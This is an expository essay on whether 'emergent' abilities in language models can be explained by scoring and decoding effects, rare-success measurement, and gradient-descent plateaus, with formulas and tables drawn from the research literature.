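# Explaining language-model abilities without emergence: gradient learning, decoding, compression and staged training

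## What is called an emergent ability and what a rival explanation has to account for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, and the trained models can translate, do arithmetic, write programs and answer exam questions. Since 2022, researchers have called some of these abilities emergent, usually because small models seemed to lack them and large models seemed to have them, with little warning at the sizes in between. Researchers still use the term and still disagree about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, introduces the subject with the 2022 definition, then adds that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

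The rival explanations are all fairly ordinary. They are based on how models learn by gradient descent, how people sample and score answers, how prediction forces compression, and how one stage of training prepares a model for the next. Judging them requires some knowledge of how the models are built.

### How a model learns and how it answers

Training starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model reads a passage and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token; the passage itself supplies the right answer. The loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

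$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $N$ for the number of tokens. A token that the model had put at one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Gradient descent then changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

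$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Much of the early evidence on emergence concerns GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and every size read 300 billion tokens. The largest took in 3.2 million tokens per step, which works out at roughly a hundred thousand steps.

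These formulas don't mention arithmetic, but if a web page contains "556 + 497 = 1053", a model that gives the digits of 1053 more probability after the equals sign has a lower loss on that page. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the parameters to raise that probability.

To get text out of the model, a separate procedure picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, with a temperature $T$ that reshapes the probabilities first:

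$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score that the network gives to token $i$. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$. Sampling picks the second one three times in ten, and at $T=0.5$ about two times in ten. Greedy decoding never picks it. So an answer depends on the decoding rule as well as on the parameters, and a test score depends on both.

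Developers now train language models in stages, and the first, pre-training, is prediction of broad text. They often add mid-training, which is more prediction on selected data, and then post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The base model is the model before whichever later stage is being discussed. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which let outsiders compare stages. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses three successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taken after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and at the end of training.

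OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 without fine-tuning it. Each prompt gave the task as an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one solved example (one-shot), or with several (few-shot). Doing a task this way, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

### The 2022 definition and the case of addition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They write that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted accuracy against training computation or the number of parameters, and looked for a curve that stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Each point on such a curve is a separate model at the end of its training.

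Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show an abrupt gain, with data from the GPT-3 paper. In that test, the models answered 2,000 problems with random numbers below 1,000. The prompt included fifty solved examples, and only exactly correct answers counted. The five largest models scored as follows, with two-digit addition for comparison.

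| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 three-digit sums right, the 13-billion model 168, and the largest about 1,600. Over the same range, the loss on general text fell smoothly, close to a power law in training compute, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ganguli and colleagues see no contradiction, because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, and performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves, just as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average.

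The original data include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap where most of the rise occurs, so the rise could be abrupt or fairly even. The scores also depend on the prompt in odd ways. On two-digit sums, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 73% with one solved example but only 55.5% with fifty. Memorised answers cannot account for much of the success, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which looks like a calculation error.

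Newer models of similar size do much better. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested base models on three-digit addition with a single solved example. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters got 99% right, Gemma 2 with 9 billion got 98.5%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion got 100%. Their problems were easier because none required carrying, but that does not account for the whole difference. About one random three-digit sum in six needs no carrying ($0.55^3 \approx 0.17$). Even if all 18 correct answers from GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model were on such sums, it would have solved only about 5% of them.

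So a network of about 7 billion parameters is big enough for this kind of addition, and any explanation that requires a larger one must be wrong. The newer models were trained on far more text. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) puts the pre-training data of OLMo 2 at 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as much as GPT-3's. That is surely part of the difference, though data quality and architecture also changed. "Scale" is ambiguous here because it can refer to parameters or training text. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, propose defining a large language model by the amount of its training text rather than its number of parameters.

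Wei and colleagues did not treat their thresholds as fixed. They pointed to 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat guessing while two models more than twice its size did not. A rival explanation has to account for the shape of the performance curves. Both sides agree that the larger models could do things the smaller ones could not, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* noted in its 2024 account of the dispute.

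### Three claims under one word

The 2022 definition calls an ability emergent if it appears suddenly among models that have finished training, ordered from small to large.

People also use "emergent" for a sudden change in one model during a single training run. Ganguli and colleagues mention in a footnote that this happens in small networks learning algorithmic tasks, and call it grokking. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader example. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and had hardly any in-context learning before then.

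In the remaining use, an ability counts as emergent because nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this usage in work on numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. Wei and colleagues also use it when they call few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because pre-training does not explicitly include them. The word "explicitly" matters because GPT-3's developers did not set out to teach it addition, but its training text surely contained sums, and the loss on those sums counted like the loss on anything else. If an ability were emergent only when nothing of the kind occurred in training, few abilities of a model trained on much of the web would qualify.

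In real data, one of these claims can hold without the others. If larger models also go through the transition that Olsson's group saw, and do so within the first 5 billion tokens, then every size has made the change by the end of a 300-billion-token run, and a plot against model size shows no jump from it. An ability can also be new to the model and still grow gradually. The GPT-3 team made up word puzzles that they thought unlikely to occur in the training text, such as restoring a word whose letters had been rotated. Few-shot accuracy on that puzzle rose from 4.6% in the smallest model to 37.9% in the largest, with a gain at every step up in size. There is no sudden learning to explain in this case, but a rival explanation still has to account for how a model solves puzzles it never saw.

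### Four mechanisms and how to test them

Gradient descent can produce long plateaus and sudden drops in loss, because some parts of a solution bring little benefit until other parts are in place. Decoding and scoring can turn a gradual shift in probabilities into an abrupt change in answers. This is the reasoning behind the much-debated claim that the jumps come from the metric, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) accordingly attributes some apparent emergence to the "model-decoder pair". Compression favours general rules, since a network with limited capacity predicts varied text better by storing a method of adding than by storing a list of sums. Staged training can make an ability look new at a late stage when an earlier stage had already built most of it.

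Krakauer and colleagues give a similar list, writing that "learning, inference, compression, and perhaps development" adequately describe most of what people call emergent in these models. They assert this more than they show it. Showing it requires testing each mechanism, and three tests seem reasonable.

A rival explanation should predict the shape of the curve, including the jump. Wei and colleagues mention one attempt, which is that a task with $l$ sequential steps might need a network at least about $l$ layers deep. This predicts a threshold, but it fits addition badly. GPT-3 had 32 layers at 6.7 billion parameters and 40 at 13 billion, and it is hard to see why a three-digit sum would take more than 32 steps and fewer than 40.

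A rival explanation should predict new cases in advance, because almost any mechanism can be made to fit a jump that has already been observed. For example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had proposed. By contrast, McCoy, Hardy, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that models learn to predict internet text, and reasoned that accuracy should depend on how probable the task, the input and the correct output each are, even where probability ought to be irrelevant. Experimenters can use that prediction to look for failures that no one has found yet.

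**Does intervening on the proposed cause change the ability?** Baeumel and colleagues tested this for addition in trained models. They identified groups of neurons tied to each digit position and, while the model worked on 347 + 231, replaced a group's activity with activity recorded during 261 + 512. Swapping only the units group should change the answer from 578 to 573, because the other sum, 773, ends in 3. In their illustration it did. Across 200 pairs of problems, the swap gave the predicted hybrid answer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. This is good evidence that these neurons help to produce particular digits, though the groups were large, averaging about 60% of the neurons in the layers concerned.

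An experiment like that gives evidence about how a finished model adds, but not about how it learned to. Testing the four mechanisms requires intervening earlier or later. Researchers have to change the training data, the network's capacity, the order of the stages or the decoding rule, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the ability changes. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) apply a related standard, asking whether an internal mechanism tracks an ability and whether altering that mechanism changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have never been tested this way.

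## How scoring and greedy answers turn gradual improvement into a jump

The scoring rule is the easiest thing to change, because researchers can regrade the same answers without retraining the model. In GPT-3's addition test, an answer with one wrong digit scored zero, the same as gibberish. Simple arithmetic shows how such a rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

### Answers in which every token counts

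Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, whatever happens at the other positions. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then $p$ multiplied by itself $L$ times, or $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
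| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer and adds about 3 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more errors and adds 32 points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built their case on this formula. They assume, for illustration, that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Since the loss is minus the log of $p$, this gives

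$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{-a}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{-a}}$$

with $a$ and $c$ positive constants. They concede that the tokens of an answer are not really independent (one missed carry can spoil two digits), but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

In this formula $L$ only multiplies the loss, so on a logarithmic horizontal axis a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its steepness. For any $L$, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold to take accuracy from 10% to 90%. Exact-match scoring therefore explains why small models get almost nothing right and why accuracy on longer answers rises later. It explains a fast rise only if the loss on the answer's tokens falls much faster than the loss on general text.

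### One rival token

The formula describes a model whose answers are sampled. Greedy decoding adds a threshold. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. When the right one has probability 0.45, greedy decoding always outputs the other, but once it rises to 0.55, greedy decoding always outputs the right one, though the loss at that position has only fallen from 0.80 to 0.60. With more than two possible tokens, the right one can be chosen with a probability below one half, as long as every other token is less likely. Multiple-choice grading has the same threshold when a question counts as right if the correct option has more probability than any other.

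That is a jump on one question. A test score averages over many, and if each question crosses its threshold at a different model size, the score climbs gradually. A formula in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) shows how much depends on this. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the log probability of each token, so that a right token with probability $q$ beats a single rival with probability

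$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln q - \ln(1-q)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the noise stands for differences between questions. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the rise from 0.45 to 0.55 lifts the success rate from 8% to 92%. With $\sigma = 1$ it lifts it from 44% to 56%. Greedy decoding makes a whole benchmark jump only if the questions are very alike.

### Grading the same answers again

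Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tried this on GPT-3 and its InstructGPT versions. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. They then graded the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the right answer. This distance is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it falls linearly as $p$ rises. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

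They also kept exact-match scoring and wrote more test problems. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four models through OpenAI's interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They list the scarcity of large models among the reasons a published curve can look abrupt. That scarcity is an equally good reason to be careful about calling a curve smooth when its largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

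Their evidence from BIG-bench, a public collection of at least 220 tasks for language models, is broader and more indirect. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score, which is the range of the results divided by their typical change from one model size to the next. Of 39 metrics, at most five ever produced a high score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tasks use those metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

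A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-bench outputs are public. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading and applied the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when a set of images counted only if every label in it was right. These experiments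 show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they can't show that the metric caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their paper does not rule out real emergence.

### Is edit distance a fair measure?

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance can reward badly wrong answers. If the correct sum is 9724, the answers 2724 and 9725 are both one replacement away, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by only 1. A model could even improve its distance by learning how many digits a sum should have. So a smooth curve in edit distance shows steady improvement in some aspect of the outputs, but not necessarily in addition.

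It is fair to object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, but this only partly weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Their argument depends on the probability of each correct digit growing gradually, and edit distance is rough evidence for that. The probabilities themselves would be better evidence.

Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic accuracy axis used for the results from the larger test sets. On such an axis, a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks as tall as a rise from 1% to 100%. The three largest GPT-3 models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% on three-digit addition, which appear as two almost equal steps. A logarithmic axis is useful for checking whether small models score above zero and follow $p^L$, but it is poor for judging whether accuracy jumped. The 2022 claims were about accuracy on an ordinary axis.

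A gentler metric than exact match may not be preferable. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares exact match to a hurdle. An athlete's jumping height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing one metre rises sharply. For many tasks, clearing the hurdle is what matters. A long chain of reasoning with one wrong step may be worthless, and it is often impossible to split a task into predictable steps before someone has solved it.

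### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoid the argument about metrics by keeping exact match and measuring it more finely. A model that solves one problem in 100,000 will almost certainly score zero on a test of 2,000 problems, because it has a 2% chance of getting any right. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to each question until $r$ of them are right, where $r$ is 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples. Sampling stops at about 100,000 attempts if the model keeps failing. The method suits only tasks on which guessing scores about zero. This excludes multiple choice, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

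Hu and colleagues trained their own models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found success rates of around one in 100,000 in the small ones, rising steadily with size. If accuracy follows the formula above, then taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

$$\log(-\log \text{accuracy}) = \text{constant} - a \log N$$

Because the trend was a straight line, they could fit it to the smaller models' results and extend it to predict the largest model's score. Their most accurate prediction was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted 5.987% and the 2.4-billion-parameter model scored 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers had cited as emergent, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. That prediction is still quite good, given that an ordinary test would have scored all of these models close to zero.

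Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-bench tasks that require the model to pick up a deliberately unnatural pattern from four examples. On five of them, the line bent downwards instead. This means that $a$ itself grew as the models got larger, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts on every question, so those curves are missing points. Each task had only 20 questions, and none of the models was large.

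Hu and colleagues prove that the need to get several steps right cannot produce this bend if each step follows its own straight line. The line for the whole task is then either straight or bends the other way, because the easy steps improve early and the hardest one limits the whole task. They suggest instead that a model contains several routes to an answer, and that one which improves faster with size eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two routes fits their data well, though they call their test of the idea superficial.

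GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition show a similar bend. They give an $a$ of about 0.06 between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 0.95 between 6.7 and 175 billion. This check is rough because the models answered each problem once instead of thousands of times, and a mixture of easy and hard sums could also bend the line. The small models may also have recalled their few right answers, since 17of the problems appeared in the training data, which is roughly enough to account for them. Whatever the cause, $p^L$ with a steadily falling loss does not reproduce this well-known jump.

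### What a curve through a thousand models can conceal

Another way to look for jumps is to compare far more models. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) fitted smooth curves of benchmark score against parameter count for 1,186 models from a public leaderboard. They saw no flat stretch followed by a leap, and concluded that the abilities do not appear suddenly. Sun and Wang published a later version in 2025 and, according to Berti and colleagues, found continuous curves over both 1,186 and 4,569 models.

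Even in a large sample, pooling results from different models can make abrupt changes look gradual. If twenty model families each jumped from 0% to 80% at a single size, and those sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 billion parameters, the average score would climb in small, even steps. Models on a leaderboard differ in architecture, training text and fine-tuning, so the sizes at which they jump, if they do, should differ too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect among small networks that differed only in random seed. The average over many runs rose fairly smoothly, while single runs jumped.

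The fitting method also favours smoothness, since a smooth curve cannot contain a vertical step. Many of the models are also similar to each other. In the 2024 data, 54% had the Llama architecture and 63% were fine-tuned versions, many of which presumably share a few base models. A fifth of the models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, and only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion. The data therefore contain far fewer than 1,186 independent observations, particularly at the sizes where GPT-3's addition improved sharply.

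On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Sun and colleagues found no increase in scores across the smallest fifth of the models, those below 1.31 billion parameters, which fits poorly with their conclusion. Several of their curves also fluctuated above about 7 billion parameters. Their result is good evidence against a universal size at which all models gain an ability, but little evidence about whether a single model family, trained in one way, gains one suddenly.

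Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create a jump. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty. They found that as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose and then fell. The two trends cancelled at first, leaving the overall score flat. It rose sharply once both groups were improving.

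### The jumps that remain

If a finer measure of the same outputs rises steadily, the jump comes from the scoring. This explains the jumps on LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks and probably the one on GPT-3's four-digit addition, though four models are weak evidence for the addition result. Small test sets explain many of the zero scores that make an ability look absent, as with Emoji Movie.

This explanation helps less with prediction, the other half of the 2022 definition. The computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. A follow-up paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), largely supports her point for multiple-choice tests. On one science benchmark, the log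 probability of the right answer rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with the probabilities of the listed wrong options, that share fell to 40%. A forecast therefore has to account for the specific wrong answers as well as the right one. Using the Brier score did not fix the problem, so even a continuous metric can be hard to predict.

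Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues cite tasks on which performance jumps even when scores give partial credit, and work by Du and colleagues that finds sharp improvements under continuous scores. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous loss, their networks still fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. Abrupt gains also occur within single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such gains in Pythia, a family of openly published models, to the moment when a model learns certain attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. A scoring rule cannot change those weights, so these gains must come from training.

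## Why gradient descent learns in plateaus and sudden drops

In many small networks, the loss stays almost level for most of the training run and then drops within a short stretch, even though gradient descent changes the parameters only a little at each step and follows the same update rule throughout. This happens largely because the weights in one layer multiply those in the next, and it occurs even in a model with only two weights.

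### Two weights that multiply

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and the right answer is always $s$ times the input. The model is correct when $ab = s$, and its loss is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps. Each weight's rate of change has the other weight as a factor. If $b$ is close to zero, changing $a$ hardly affects the output, so $a$ hardly moves. Likewise, $b$ hardly moves when $a$ is small.

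Let the two weights start equal and write $u$ for their product. Then $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, and because $a^2 = b^2 = u$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. This is the S-shaped curve of a population that grows in proportion to its size until it runs out of room. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived it for networks made of linear layers. With $s = 1$ and a start of 0.0001, it gives:

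| Time | Product of the weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

Half the learning is done by time 4.6, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2. The product grows about sevenfold per unit of time from the beginning, but its fifty-fold growth from 0.0001 to 0.005 lowers the loss by only 1%, so early progress barely shows in the loss. Starting at 0.00000001 instead doubles the time to the halfway point, to 9.2, but the rise still takes 2.2.

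A model with a single weight has no plateau. Its weight follows $dw/dt = s - w$, so it changes fastest at the start and is halfway to $s$ at time 0.69. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) draws the same contrast between shallow networks, which approach the answer exponentially, and deep ones, which follow the S-curve. But with $s = 1$, the single weight takes 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%, the same as the model that multiplies weights, so the multiplication here delays the rise without making it faster.

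The plateau appears only if both weights start small. Gradient descent keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so a weight that starts large stays large. If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0.0001, the product is again 0.0001, but the model gets halfway to its target at about time 0.6, with no plateau. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends this to linear networks, where the same architecture gives S-shaped or exponential learning curves depending on how the layers are initialized.

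A smaller target also delays learning. With $s = 0.25$ and a start of 0.0001, the halfway point comes at about 15.6, more than three times as late. In a network with many inputs and outputs, $s$ is the strength of the correlation between an input pattern and an output pattern. Each such pair has its own S-curve, at least for uncorrelated inputs and suitably chosen starting weights, so the network learns the more strongly correlated pairs first.

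Saxe and colleagues checked this with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula closely. A nonlinear network did too, though they warn that the match probably depends on the problem.

### From one saddle point to the next

When both weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, so neither weight changes. This is called a saddle point because the loss falls if both weights increase but rises if one increases and the other decreases. The loss plateaus while the model is close to this point. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, every point with zero gradient is either a saddle point or a best possible solution, so training can stall for a long time but can't settle in a worse minimum.

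A network can pass several saddle points in one training run. For example, suppose a network learns two independent patterns with strengths 1 and 0.25, and its learned strength for each starts at 0.0001. Its loss falls from 0.53 to 0.03 by time 6, when it has nearly learned the strong pattern. The loss is still 0.026 at time 11, when the second drop begins. Between the drops, the network is near a saddle point where it has learned the strong pattern but its weights for the weak one are still close to zero.

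Researchers call this movement saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied it in a class of nonlinear networks, near saddle points where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They proved that a network starting close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time. The weights of those neurons meanwhile remain tiny but settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle point with more active neurons. They have not proved that this move happens, and nobody has proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

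How long the first plateau lasts depends heavily on how many small factors the model multiplies. Here are the halfway times for one, two and three equal weights whose product should reach 1:

| Weights multiplied | Product starts at 0.0001 | Product starts at 0.00000001 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 463 | 2.0 |

With three weights and the smaller start, the model spends more than 99% of the time to the halfway point making no visible progress.

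Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that deep nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. When the first $r$ layers start with weights of a small size $\varepsilon$ and the other layers start at ordinary size, the time to leave the first saddle point depends on $r$. With one small layer, the time stays about the same however small $\varepsilon$ is. With two, it grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and with three or more, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^{r-2}$. With four small layers, for example, halving $\varepsilon$ makes the plateau about four times as long. The escape time is also inversely proportional to $\Gamma$, which measures how strongly the inputs, taken one at a time, correlate with the target. The total number of layers and their width affect only the constant factor.

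Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs. They fixed the constant from one condition and used it to predict the escape times in the others, and the predictions closely matched the measured times. They also found that the predictions held under ordinary gradient descent on small batches, although the theory assumes infinitely small steps.

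The theorem covers only the departure from the first saddle point, in fully connected networks with smooth units and a single numerical output. It doesn't produce a staircase, because when the target contains several patterns, such a network learns them together as it leaves that saddle point. The networks in the 2013 theory have many outputs and can learn patterns one by one. Language models also have many outputs, one for each possible token, but Rawal and DeWeese leave the case of many outputs open.

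### Sparse parity

The theorem also requires $\Gamma$ to be above zero, but in some tasks the network has no such correlation to start from. In sparse parity, the input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the answer is whether an odd or even number of $k$ particular bits are 1. The network has to learn from examples which bits count. If three of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess that includes only two of the right three predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so partial progress toward the right set does not improve accuracy.

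Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They used standard starting weights and new random examples at every step. Most networks stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly reached perfect accuracy. The loss plateaued along with the accuracy, so using a continuous metric, which removed some of the jumps in benchmark scores, does not remove this one.

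Several results are evidence against the idea that the network tries sets at random until it finds the right one, although it looks that way. A random search is more likely to finish on its first try than on any later one, and the probability falls with each try, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million training runs. Repeated runs from the same starting weights, with different examples, finished at similar times. A random search would also speed up in proportion to the network's width, but in the experiments the benefit of extra width levelled off.

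From the first step, the gradient contains a faint signal about which bits matter. Barak and colleagues showed this for a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is slightly larger in size for the relevant bits than for the others. The difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. That is many more than are needed in principle to identify the bits, but far fewer than the number of steps in a search that grows exponentially with $n$. Gradient descent amplifies the difference step by step.

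Barak and colleagues measured this amplification by tracking the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, long before the accuracy changed. It also behaved differently when they trained on noise, so it reflects more than training time.

They proved how abrupt the change is in an idealised network. This network splits the input into $k$ groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight $w$ grows at the rate $w^{k-1}$, as $k$ equal weights do early on in the multiplication examples above. For three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent with at least 49% error approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

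Two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 polynomial units had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. So even a task with no partial credit does not cause a sudden drop in every architecture. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks also requires very large batches and special starting weights, although the experiments worked with batches of a single example. Barak and colleagues leave open whether language contains subtasks like parity, and much of the relevance to language models depends on that.

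### What happens inside a transformer's plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for hidden progress in small transformers, including in their attention to earlier tokens. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve this task perfectly, but its loss levels off before it drops.

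During the plateau, the model had already learned the easy part, copying the first number. For the remaining positions, it tended to repeat itself. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal vectors for different positions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). On sums of numbers with up to four digits, the part learned early was the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1.

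Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of attention that went to the relevant inputs. It rose from near zero to about 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely changed.

That order of events suggests that attention is the bottleneck. In one experiment to test this, the researchers multiplied the attention on the relevant inputs by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and reduced the repetition, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both.

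In another experiment, researchers froze the attention and embedding weights from a fully trained model and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they froze the trained feed-forward layers or the trained embeddings alone. Only the trained attention weights removed the plateau, so the effect did not come simply from giving the model part of the finished solution.

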